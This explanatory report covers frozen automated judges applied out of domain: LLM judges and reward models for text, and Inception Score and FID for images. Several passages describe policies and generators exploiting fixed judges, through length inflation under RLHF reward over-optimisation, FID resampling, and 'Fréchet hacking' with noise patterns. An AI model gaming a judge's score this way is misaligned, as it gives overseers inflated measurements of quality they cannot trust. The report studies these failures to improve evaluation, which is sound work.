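# Frozen judges applied far outside the domain they were trained on

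## What a frozen judge is and when it is out of its domain

An automated judge is a program that scores or compares pieces of work, such as images, translations, chatbot answers or research reports. Developers use these judges to rank AI systems, to choose the best of several outputs, and to provide the score that a model is trained to raise. A *frozen judge* is an automated judge whose weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) stay fixed while the material it scores changes. The material usually changes, because new models write differently and users bring new tasks. A judge is *out of domain* when the material it scores differs in kind from its training data.

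Frozen judges come in several forms. Some image scores use a *feature extractor*, a fixed network that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers. The Fréchet Inception Distance, for example, uses one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A *reward model* scores an output with a single number and is usually trained on pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred. A general language model can also act as a judge if it is prompted or fine-tuned to compare two answers. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that fine-tuning is appealing because a small specialised judge can match a larger prompted model, with less of the usual bias towards style, length and the order of the answers.

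The *target quality* is whatever the judge is supposed to measure. Researchers usually determine it from human ratings or a known correct answer. *Validity* is how well the judge's scores track the target quality on a given kind of material, so the same judge can have high validity on one kind and low validity on another. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the same judges rank differently from one benchmark to the next. When the two answers swapped positions, three of 16 judges reversed their verdicts at least 2.4 times as often on a harder benchmark as on an easier one, while two frontier models reversed theirs less often on the harder one.

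### Why people freeze judges

The main reason is comparability, since even a sensible replacement for a judge can reorder the field. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five language-model judges the same 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models. They then compared each judge's ranking of the nine competing systems with the ranking from the users' votes. On Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, the judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Put differently, the two best judges got 2 of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order and the worst judge got 15 wrong. A developer who swaps judges halfway through a project therefore can't easily tell a better system from a different ruler. (Freezing guarantees only that the ruler is the same one. It may still measure something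 else on new material.)

Keeping a judge current is also expensive, because it means buying new reference labels repeatedly. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), a reference label cost 16 times as much as a judge's score, even though the reference was itself a language model, GPT-5. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes fresh human comparisons as costly and slow, and describes retraining a reward model after every update of the model that learns from it as computationally infeasible.

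People also freeze judges to keep the training signal steady, on the usual reasoning that a model learning from a score should be scored the same way at every step. This looks like the weakest reason for freezing. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, refitted their judge repeatedly during training and saw no instability, though they used small models (3 and 4 billion parameters) and a judge simple enough to refit with little compute.

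### Question shift and response shift

The material a judge scores can differ from its training data in the tasks or prompts (*question shift*) or in the answers, for example because a newer model wrote them (*response shift*). Singh and colleagues make the same distinction in their formal description of a judge's input.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) produced each shift separately in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. For question shift, which they call prompt shift, they trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The same annotators labelled both. For response shift, they kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset, and had versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers.

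Outside such experiments, question shift rarely occurs without response shift, because new kinds of questions tend to produce new kinds of answers. A model answering chemistry questions, for example, uses different words and formats from one summarising forum posts. But responses can easily shift while the questions stay the same, as when a lab runs each new model on the same test prompts.

### When a cue changes its meaning

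Neither shift is necessarily harmful. The effect depends largely on the *cues* the judge relies on, which are features of an answer that correlated with quality in the training data. Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. The judge receives unfamiliar answers, but what makes an answer good is the same, so any given input has the same probability of each label as before. In other cases, the relation between the cue and the target quality changes, and a judge can fail even on answers that look familiar.

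Suppose a judge has learned a single rule, "longer is better", from requests for explanations, where the longer answer is better in 90% of pairs. It always picks the longer answer, so it is right on 90% of those pairs. If it is then applied to short factual questions, where extra length is mostly padding and the longer answer is better in only 40% of pairs, its accuracy falls to 40%, which is worse than chance. The judge has not changed, and the answer lengths could even have the same distribution in both sets.

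Real judges use a mix of cues, so the drop is smaller and harder to notice. If a judge decides half of all pairs by length and uses better cues to get 80% of the other half right, the same change of domain lowers its accuracy from 85% to 60%.

In real preference data the length cue is much weaker than 90%. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, checked how often the longer answer was the preferred one in three datasets:

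- 55.7% for WebGPT (long answers to open questions)
- 59.6% for technical questions from Stack Exchange
- 63.1% for a set of synthetic conversations

The reward models trained on this data nonetheless relied heavily on length. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.55 to 0.72. Rebalancing the WebGPT data so that length favoured neither answer reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. This suggests that the model had mostly learned to judge answers by their length.

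Removing a judge's preference for length can also cause errors, because longer answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two ways of removing the preference more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer. Developers can also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on grade-school maths problems that compared a wrong answer with a correct one, which was either concise (about 170 words) or padded (about 480). Padding doesn't make a correct answer wrong, so a judge should do equally well on both versions. An older reward model did better with the padded version. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, did worse with it, and could score a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their preference for longer answers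 had been replaced by something closer to a preference for shorter ones, which is just as tied to its domain.

### Four kinds of validity

Whether a judge is good enough also depends on what somebody wants to do with its scores. Four uses make different demands:

- *Ranking systems* means putting whole systems in the right order, on average over many outputs.
- *Ranking single outputs* means picking the better of two particular answers.
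- *Absolute levels* are right when the judge's average score equals the true average, so that a report of "72% acceptable" is correct.
- *Calibration* is agreement between the judge's scores or stated confidence and the actual rate of correct or good outputs. Of the verdicts a calibrated judge gives with 90% confidence, 90% are right.

A judge can rank systems well while getting many single outputs wrong, because errors that favour no particular system average out. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed only weakly with individual votes (0.27 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but its ranking of the nine systems had a tau of 0.89. Agreement was weak partly because the votes were noisy, since each comparison had only one user's vote. But averaging doesn't remove errors that favour particular systems. GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's systems far more than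 the voters did, and its ranking had a tau of 0.17. On 16 of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, Luna did not reliably reach the human conclusion at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair.

A high rank correlation can also overstate a judge's ability. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on judges of search results, points out that a large and varied set of systems is easier to rank. A judge can therefore score well on such a set and still be unable to separate the top systems, and those close comparisons are often the ones a developer cares about.

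A judge's scores can be too high or too low overall and still put systems in the right order. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025), language models marked substantially more documents as relevant than human assessors did, but they did so for all the search systems alike. The order of the systems therefore held up, although any count of relevant documents would have been too high. Landesberg and Narayan computed 95% confidence intervals from raw judge scores in 50 repeated runs, and none of the intervals contained the true value. They then fitted a correction on a small set of reference labels from one system. The correction carried over to three other systems but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose corrected scores were 0.31 too high on average. An error that differs between systems in this way can also reverse their ranking if the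 systems are close enough. Collecting more scores does not always help. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that, even on an agreed scale, there are limits to what judges' ratings can establish, and that averaging or pooling judges cannot overcome them.

A judge can lose calibration while its rankings stay the same. If its confidence rises from 80% to 99% on every verdict but the verdicts don't change, its confidence is no longer a useful guide to how often it is right. Calibration and accuracy can also fail together. If the length judge reports 90% confidence on every pair, it is perfectly calibrated on explanations but 50 points overconfident on factual questions. For this reason, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) measures reward models under question and response shift by both accuracy and expected calibration error, which is the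 average gap between confidence and the share of verdicts that are right.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a ceiling on how often a rule from one domain can be wrong in another. The theorem covers two-way decisions, which includes choosing between two answers. For any rule $h$ in a class $H$ of candidate rules,

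$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

Here $S$ is the source domain (the material the judge learned from), $T$ is the target domain (the new material), and $D_S$ and $D_T$ are their input distributions. In practice, researchers use samples to estimate the divergence, which adds a term that shrinks as the samples grow.

The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is how often the judge is wrong on material like its training data. Developers can measure it on labelled examples that they held back from training.

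The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ compares only the inputs. For any two rules in $H$, the rate at which they disagree on source material may differ from the rate at which they disagree on new material. The divergence is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of rules in $H$.

The joint error $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in $H$ achieves.

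The proof compares the judge with the best joint rule, $h^*$. On new material, the judge can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new material exceeds their rate on source material by at most half the divergence. On source material, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

For the length judge, suppose first that $H$ contains only two rules, "pick the longer" and "pick the shorter". They disagree on every pair in both domains, so the divergence is zero. The best joint rule is "pick the longer", with an error of 0.1 on explanations and 0.6 on factual questions, so $\lambda$ is 0.7. The bound is 0.1 + 0 + 0.7 = 0.8, and the true error on factual questions is 0.6. Now add a rule that uses the content and is always right. The joint error drops to zero. But the length rule disagrees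 with the content rule on 10% of the explanation pairs and 60% of the factual pairs, so half the divergence is 0.5, and the bound is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.6, which equals the true error. The same failure appears as joint error or as divergence, depending on which rules $H$ contains.

Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better it succeeds, the larger the divergence. In their tests on Amazon product reviews, with clothing reviews as the new domain, more distant source domains led to more errors. But the estimate can be too low, and the guarantee needs a figure that is never too low, which is computationally intractable to find even for simple linear rules. A classifier's failure to separate the two domains is therefore mildly reassuring at best. Large neural networks also create the opposite problem. Their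 class of possible rules is so rich that some pair of them will probably separate almost any two collections of text, which pushes the ceiling to 100% or beyond and makes it uninformative.

The joint error $\lambda$ can't be measured without labels from the new domain, because one of its two terms is the error rate there. Unlabelled examples show what the new answers look like, but not which are good. Ben-David and colleagues assumed that $\lambda$ was negligible for product reviews, which is plausible because "excellent" is praise for both a book and a deep fryer. They also note that anyone with enough labelled data to estimate $\lambda$ accurately would not need to adapt the old rule.

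Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no cleverer method gets around this. In one of their examples, points from the old and new domains alternate along a line. Every old point is labelled 0 and every new point 1. No point changes its label, so this is pure covariate shift. The points are packed so tightly that any stretch of the line holds nearly the same share of each domain, which makes the divergence tiny. A simple cut-off rule can label either domain perfectly on its own, but the best cut-off for the old points is wrong on almost every new one, and the error can't be detected from the unlabelled new points.

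### How optimisation pressure moves outputs out of domain

Selecting or training outputs for a high score from the judge, called *optimisation pressure*, can put the judge out of domain even when the task and the prompts stay the same. The simplest form is *best-of-N*, which draws N outputs and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Training updates the *policy* (the model whose outputs the judge scores) after each batch to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

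Any score is part quality and part error, so picking the highest score selects for both. Suppose that, among the outputs to one prompt, quality and the judge's error follow independent bell curves of equal width. Then on average, half of the top-scoring output's lead in score over the average output is error. Training repeats this selection many times, with each round starting from the policy the previous round produced, so the outputs drift towards regions where the judge scores too high. The judge's training data will often have barely covered those regions, since plenty of labels there would have tended to correct the error.

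Ackermann and colleagues analyse this drift as covariate shift. People's preference between two given answers stays the same throughout training, but the policy produces different answers. The reward model is the best available approximation to human preferences on the starting model's answers, and in general only there. Once the policy has moved, different parameter values for the same reward model would usually fit better, and more data from the starting model doesn't close the gap. This assumes that the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, which seems safe. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying from the starting model, which limits the drift but also limits what the policy can learn. Without enough restraint, the judge's scores keep rising while quality stalls or falls, a pattern known as reward over-optimisation.

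Length is again the clearest case. When Singhal and colleagues trained a policy on their WebGPT reward model, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length.

Wiliński and colleagues watched a frozen judge fail this way and could see that answer length was the cue responsible. Their judge was a small classifier that distinguished expert demonstrations from a model's answers using eight features, including ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, the mix of topics, and length. It scored longer answers higher. With the judge frozen and the prompts unchanged, the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with 532 in the demonstrations. By the end, the judge scored an expert demonstration above a policy answer in only about 8% of comparisons. When they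 refitted the judge to the policy's recent answers during training, length stayed near 650 tokens and the judge scored the demonstration higher in 54% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected from a judge that can't distinguish the two.

Answer quality also diverged. After learning directly from the demonstrations, the policy beat the original model in 79.0% of decided comparisons. Training against the refitted judge then raised this to 85.8%, while training against the frozen one lowered it to 58.1%. Another language model made the comparisons, and any bias it had toward long answers would have helped the frozen run. When the researchers removed length from the features, the frozen judge did almost as well as the refitted one, with 83.7% against 84.6%. Freezing did serious damage here only when the judge had a feature that the policy could easily inflate.

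## Inception-based scores on images outside ImageNet

The Inception network is an image classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. For any picture, it returns 1,000 probabilities, one for each ImageNet class (such as "airliner", "fox squirrel" or "milk can"). People who build image generators later began using it as a judge, which is far cheaper than asking people how real the pictures look. The two best-known scores based on it are the Inception Score (2016) and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, 2017). Researchers soon applied both to faces, bedrooms and other subjects that ImageNet's classes barely cover and, years later, to kinds of generator that had only recently become competitive.

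### The Inception Score

The Inception Score rewards two qualities. Each picture should clearly show one object, and the pictures together should cover many classes. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, give the estimate as

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{KL}\big(p(y\mid x_i)\,\|\,\hat p(y)\big)\Big)$$

The calculation goes as follows:

1. Generate $N$ pictures. The original recommendation was ten batches of 5,000.
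2. Run each picture $x_i$ through the network to get $p(y\mid x_i)$, its probabilities for the 1,000 classes.
3. Average those probabilities over the batch to get $\hat p(y)$, the overall mix of classes.
4. For each picture, compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which measures how far its own probabilities depart from the overall mix.
5. Average the divergences, take the exponential, and then average the results over the ten batches.

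If the network were certain about every picture and the pictures fell evenly into 40 classes, the score would be 40. So the score is roughly a count of the classes the network can clearly recognise in the pictures, and it runs from 1 to 1,000. The calculation doesn't use real photographs.

Unfamiliar pictures cause trouble in step 2, because the network has to divide its probability among 1,000 classes even when none of them fits. Barratt and Sharma measured the network's uncertainty as entropy in bits. On ImageNet photographs that it had not trained on, the average was 1.97 bits, about the uncertainty of a choice among 4 equally likely classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten everyday classes such as cat and ship, it was 4.66 bits, or about 25 classes. On random pixels it was 6.51 bits, or about 91 classes. In bits, CIFAR-10 is closer to random pixels than to ImageNet. Some of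 the extra uncertainty is harmless, since ImageNet has many breeds of cat and the network spreads its probability over them when it sees a plain cat picture. But the ten classes that the network predicted most for CIFAR-10 included "milk can" and "fox squirrel", neither of which is in CIFAR-10.

Different versions of the network also disagreed more on the unfamiliar pictures. Two versions, with ImageNet accuracies of 77.2% and 77.7%, gave the same ImageNet photographs scores that differed by 3.5%. On the same CIFAR-10 pictures, their scores were 9.7 and 10.9, a difference of 11.5%. A third version, with 75.6% accuracy, gave 11.2. Differences of this size could account for many of the advances that papers were reporting at the time. They probably arise because training constrains a network's behaviour much more on data like its training data than on other data, so ImageNet accuracy can't show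 which version is the better judge of other kinds of images.

Despite these problems, the score correlated well with people's ratings of realism in the original 2016 experiments, which used CIFAR-10. A judge can apparently rank out-of-domain pictures sensibly even when the class labels behind the ranking make little sense. Barratt and Sharma accepted the correlation but objected to treating small differences as progress and to choosing models or settings by the score, which they expected to push generators slowly towards pictures that exploit the network. To show how far this could go, they adjusted the pixels of an ordinary generator's output to make the network more confident. The pictures looked no more natural than before, yet they scored 900, when the best published scores were around 10.

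### From class labels to FID

FID compares generated images with real photographs. It uses the network's output one layer before the class probabilities, where each picture is represented by 2,048 numbers called features.

1. Take a large set of real pictures and a large set of generated ones, normally 50,000 of each.
2. Run them all through the network and keep the 2,048 features of each picture.
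3. For the real set, compute the mean of every feature, $\mu_r$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_r$, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Do the same for the generated set to get $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$.
4. Compute the distance between the two sets of statistics:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

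The first term compares the averages and the second compares the spread ($\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix). With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If real pictures had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated ones had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the FID would be 1 + 1 = 2. A lower FID is better, and it describes a set of pictures rather than any single one.

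Keeping this judge fixed means using the same software copy of Inception and the same number of images, as well as the same network. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, scored one face generator with the copies of Inception that ship with two popular software libraries and got an FID of 5.30 from one and 3.69 from the other. Using 5,000 images in each set instead of 50,000 raised the 5.30 to 11.65. Researchers who compare their own FID with one from a published table can easily get the ranking wrong if these details don't match.

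Another, more basic concern was that only one linear step separates the network's 2,048 features from its class scores, so the features largely encode ImageNet classes. Training did not push the network to keep information that doesn't help tell those classes apart.

### Seat belts, bow ties and hats

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues examined which parts of a face picture affect FID most. They computed the statistics for 49,999 generated faces, added one more, and measured how sensitive the FID was to changes in each region of that last picture. The training data was FFHQ, a collection of portrait photographs from Flickr. ImageNet has no class for a person or a face, and the most influential regions mostly lay outside the face. They coincided with the object that matched the network's top class, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a graduation cap. On pictures of cats, for which ImageNet has several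 classes, the influential regions covered the animal much better, though a washbasin in the background could still affect the score.

Heatmaps like these are suggestive, but they show sensitivity to tiny changes in one picture at a time. Kabra and Balakrishnan (2023) ran a more controlled test in *F?D*. They made 1,427 pairs of synthetic faces, with the two faces in each pair almost identical apart from one attribute, then built sets of faces that differed only in how common that attribute was. In Inception's features, a difference in the number of hats produced the largest distance, while differences in skin texture, expression and face shape produced very little. They also blurred one region at a time in real photographs. Blurring the eyes hardly changed the FID, so a generator that consistently rendered eyes badly could still have an excellent score.

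The class labels are only part of the cause, and the choice of photographs matters too. SwAV, a feature extractor that learned from ImageNet's photographs without their labels, was just as sensitive to hats, so removing the labels isn't enough to make a good judge of faces.

The choice of encoder also changed which generator won. StyleGAN2, a leading face generator, had an FID of 3.1 against 10.0 for a diffusion model. When Kabra and Balakrishnan applied the same formula to features from a face-recognition network, the diffusion model came out ahead, with 6.9 against 17.8. They collected no human ratings of these generators, so the reversal doesn't establish which order is right. A face-recognition network has blind spots of its own, since its training teaches it to ignore whatever varies between two photographs of the same person. (Medical scans are further from ImageNet than faces are,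 and the evidence on them comes later.)

### Better scores without better pictures

If objects at the edge of the picture influence FID so much, it should be possible to lower the score by getting those objects right and changing nothing else. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call such changes the *perceptual null space* of FID, because they alter the score without perceptibly altering the results.

In their first attempt, they discarded generated faces until the top predicted classes, such as "seat belt" and "bow tie", were as common as in the real photographs. This lowered the FID from 5.30 to 4.70, a change too small for a viewer to confirm or rule out by looking.

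They then went after the whole feature space:

1. They generated 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2, five times as many as they needed.
2. They gave each face a weight and adjusted the weights, step by step, to minimise the FID of the weighted set.
3. They drew 50,000 faces at random, using the weights as probabilities.

The FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, a drop of 66%, with the same generator and unedited pictures. A real improvement of that size would have been a major breakthrough and obvious at a glance, but the selected faces looked about the same as before. The highest-weighted and lowest-weighted faces both included good pictures and pictures with clear defects, in roughly equal proportions.

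Recomputed with other encoders as a check, the same Fréchet distance fell by 37% with ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, by 12.7% with SwAV, and by only 4.3% with CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with their captions. The more an encoder's training resembled Inception's, the larger the apparent improvement. In another comparison in the same work, where the difference in quality was visible, the CLIP distance differed by about 40%, which suggests that the 4.3% drop wasn't small merely because CLIP distances are less sensitive in general.

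This is the same kind of selection as the best-of-N case described earlier, applied to a whole set of pictures. It is fairly mild, with five candidates for each picture chosen, and it still requires somebody to optimise the score deliberately. The FastGAN comparison is more worrying for ordinary use because the distortion there seems to have been accidental.

FastGAN and StyleGAN2 are both generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real ones. One version, Projected FastGAN, used a discriminator built on an ImageNet classifier, which made training faster and greatly improved FID. FID is also computed with an ImageNet classifier, so it is a less independent judge of this model than it appears. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared Projected FastGAN with StyleGAN2 when the two had similar FIDs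 and covered a similar variety of faces, and found many more distortions in the Projected FastGAN faces. An earlier human study had also favoured StyleGAN2, as did the CLIP distance. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suggest that the discriminator passed on information about ImageNet classes, so the generator learned to reproduce the ImageNet-like details that FID rewards. They did not isolate this mechanism in a separate experiment, but it fits the resampling result well.

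They still found many uses for FID. Very high values reliably reveal failed training, and FID is dependable for watching a training run converge. When only a system's settings change, improvements in FID generally seem to go with better pictures. Some of these conclusions relied on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models, so they reflect experience more than measurement. The pattern for settings makes sense, though, because two versions of the same system probably handle hats and seat belts in much the same way and so share most of the error, which can't be assumed for two different architectures.

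### Diffusion models and the human test

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) showed that unfamiliar subject matter does not fully explain the problems with Inception-based scores on faces. Until then, the obvious explanation was that Inception had been trained on ImageNet, which has no face class.

The researchers collected pictures from 41 generators: 13 trained on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on FFHQ faces and 8 on photographs of bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants looked at pictures one at a time and decided whether each was real or generated, giving 207,000 responses. The researchers ranked the generators by human error rate, which is how often people answered wrongly. A higher rate means more convincing pictures.

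Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, fooled people significantly more often than any other type of model on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, which contains faces, they matched GANs. Yet GANs often had better FIDs. Outside CIFAR-10, no common score computed from Inception's features correlated strongly with the human results, even on ImageNet, the dataset Inception was trained on.

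In this report's terms, a move from ImageNet's subjects to faces is a question shift, while a new type of generator drawing the same subjects is a response shift. FID did better on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, the opposite of what we would expect if question shift were the main problem. Its ranking went wrong on ImageNet even though the subjects were familiar and the generators were not, so response shift alone seems to be enough to break it. The good result on CIFAR-10 is probably partly due to the wide range of quality among its 13 generators, which makes them easier to rank. They included older types whose images people recognized as fake much more easily.

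But novelty doesn't explain why diffusion models in particular lost out. Inception trained only on real photographs, so pictures from a GAN were just as new to it. Stein and colleagues put the blame on the features. Their heatmaps showed that even on ImageNet the influential regions tend to sit on a single object, whereas a person deciding whether a picture is real can use all of it. There is another possible reason, which they did not test. Researchers had spent years choosing GAN designs by their FIDs, so by 2023 the surviving designs may have suited this judge unusually well. That would be the slow drift that Barratt and Sharma had warned about, with a whole research field applying the optimisation pressure. (The diffusion models had some of this too, since the study used the settings with the lowest FID for every generator.)

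Two checks by Stein and colleagues make it hard to defend the FID ranking by appealing to diversity, which FID measures along with realism but the participants did not judge. The first tested whether diffusion models make convincing pictures of too few kinds, in which case FID would be right to mark them down. Within each ImageNet class, GigaGAN, a large GAN, was further from the diversity of real photographs than most of the diffusion models were, yet it had a better FID. The second tested whether participants had mistaken rare pictures for fakes, which would have penalised the more varied generators. Among real photographs, the researchers found no sign that unusual ones were more likely to be mistaken for fakes.

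The study found little wrong with the Fréchet formula itself. When the researchers kept it but replaced Inception with DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels on a much larger and more varied collection of images, most of the disagreement with people disappeared. SwAV and a small version of CLIP, which other researchers had proposed earlier as replacements, did poorly. DINOv2 is also a frozen judge, and the study shows only that it suited the generators of 2023, none of which had trained on its features.

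### Training a generator on FID

Until recently, researchers could optimise FID only indirectly, by trying changes and keeping those that scored well. Every step of the formula is differentiable, so in principle a generator could learn from it directly, but a reliable FID needs tens of thousands of pictures and a training step can handle perhaps a thousand. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) get around this limit by keeping a running average of the feature statistics over many recent pictures. They use that average to compute the distance, then adjust the generator using only the latest batch of 1,024.

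Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set have an FID of 1.68 rather than zero because they are compared with the training photographs, which are different pictures. A generator that makes each picture in a single pass through the network reached 0.72. Taken literally, this lower score means that the generated pictures resemble the training photographs more than the validation photographs do.

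In a separate test, however, 17 participants cast 2,929 votes on pairs of picture grids and chose real photographs over the best generator's pictures more often than the reverse. That generator was closely related to the one with an FID of 0.72. It had trained on Inception and two other encoders, had an FID of 0.77, and was much closer to real photographs on the broader measure described below, so it would be surprising if the 0.72 version had done better. FID may still be useful for ranking generators, but its absolute value no longer means much at this end of the scale, because a value below that of real photographs can't mean that the generated pictures are more realistic than real ones.

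Yang and colleagues report that for generators already built to work in one step, training on Inception's features made the pictures look better and improved their scores on most other encoders. They also used this training to make JiT, a family of diffusion models that normally takes 50 steps to make a picture, work in one. The smallest model's FID improved from 3.71 to 0.76, but its average distance from real photographs over six encoders worsened from 15.65 to 22.48 times that of the validation photographs. Going from 50 steps to one may reduce quality somewhat, but it need not reduce it nearly that much, since a one-step version trained on three encoders reached 5.53.

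Yang and colleagues also deliberately pushed the training to an extreme, with a learning rate 100 times the usual one. The resulting generator had an Inception Score of 660, against 232 for real photographs, and an FID of 2.09, better than the starting generator's 3.31. Its pictures had obvious defects and unnatural colours, but anyone looking only at the two Inception-based scores would have called this an improvement. They compare the problem to over-optimisation of reward models for text.

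Van Assel, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) found the same thing with a different method in *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space*. They trained one-step generators from scratch by matching generated pictures to real ones in the feature space of a fixed encoder, and varied only the encoder. The generator trained with an encoder they had built to imitate Inception had an FID of 4.88, better than the 6.66 of a generator whose encoder had been trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. But its pictures looked clearly worse, and its CLIP distance was 78, against 26 for the other generator. The remaining three generators had better FIDs, between 3.46 and 3.84, and better CLIP distances than the one trained with the Inception imitator, so FID ranked that generator fourth out of five when it should have been last.

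### Averaging over six encoders

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose is to ask several encoders at once. Raw distances can't be averaged, because their scales differ by orders of magnitude from one encoder to another. So they divide each distance by the distance that real validation photographs get from the same encoder. For an encoder $\phi$, with generated pictures $G$, training photographs $T$ and validation photographs $V$,

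$$\mathrm{FDr}_\phi(G) = \frac{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(G,T)}{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(V,T)}, \qquad \mathrm{FDr}^6(G) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\mathrm{FDr}_{\phi_i}(G)$$

Here $\mathrm{FD}_\phi$ is the FID formula with $\phi$'s features in place of Inception's. Real validation photographs score exactly 1 by construction. The researchers describe a ratio of 2 as twice as far from the training photographs, but the formula gives a squared distance, so the distance itself is about 1.4 times as large.

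The six encoders differ in design and training. Inception and ConvNeXt-v2 are convolutional networks, an older design that builds up from small patches of the picture. The other four are vision transformers: DINOv2 and MAE, which learned from pictures alone, and SigLIP2 and CLIP, which learned from pictures with text. The results for JiT-H, the largest model in the JiT family, show what the average adds and where it is weak:

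| Pictures | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JiT-H, 50 steps, before training on a distance | 1.18 | 2.52 | 4.28 | 5.65 | 11.91 | 20.40 | 7.66 |
| One step, trained on Inception | 0.43 | 1.92 | 5.39 | 13.21 | 20.70 | 19.44 | 10.18 |
| One step, trained on Inception, MAE and SigLIP2 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 2.10 | 0.43 | 1.68 | 10.37 | 2.65 |

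Training on Inception cut Inception's own ratio by almost two thirds and more than doubled MAE's. This showed up in the average but not in FID. But the version trained on three encoders improved on all six, including the three it had never trained on, which is decent evidence that its pictures really got better.

But the last row also shows the average becoming less reliable. Three of the six encoders now place the generated pictures closer to the training photographs than real ones are, as Inception alone had done. CLIP, which was not used in the training, still has a ratio above 10 and supplies about 65% of the total. The average is therefore largely a CLIP score for this model, and a developer could try to improve it by training against CLIP too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on which encoders are included, inherits the Gaussian assumption behind the Fréchet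 distance, and cannot replace human evaluation.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, make the stronger objection that any fixed set of encoders can be exploited. They call this *Fréchet hacking* and demonstrate it in two ways. First, they kept a generator unchanged and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images, solely to lower the FID. The noise was plainly visible, yet the FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. Second, they followed the smallest JiT model while it trained on Inception's features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its Inception ratio improved by 29.4% while its CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%. The second result is perhaps more useful in practice, because it came from ordinary training that went on too long, and a developer checking one additional encoder could have noticed and stopped.

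More fixed encoders would cover more kinds of defect, but Gao and colleagues point out that they also use more memory and computation, and may still miss new defects that appear as the generator adapts. The researchers instead let one encoder change during training. The generator first takes a step to reduce the distance between its pictures and the real ones. The adaptive encoder then takes a step to increase that distance, which brings out the remaining differences, and the two keep alternating. The encoder could increase the distance just by making all its features larger, so the researchers rescale them at every step to give real pictures a standard mean and spread, and training failed without this rescaling.

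They scored the results with ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, the three encoders that no generator had trained on. For JiT-H, the average over these three was 4.44 after training on fixed encoders alone and 2.93 with the adaptive encoder added. The adaptive encoder started as a copy of Inception. Adding the same copy but keeping it frozen made all their measures worse, while letting it change improved all of them. This is good evidence that keeping the target fixed caused much of the damage, and that Inception's particular weaknesses were not the only problem. It also agrees with what Wiliński and colleagues found for text when they refitted their judge during training.

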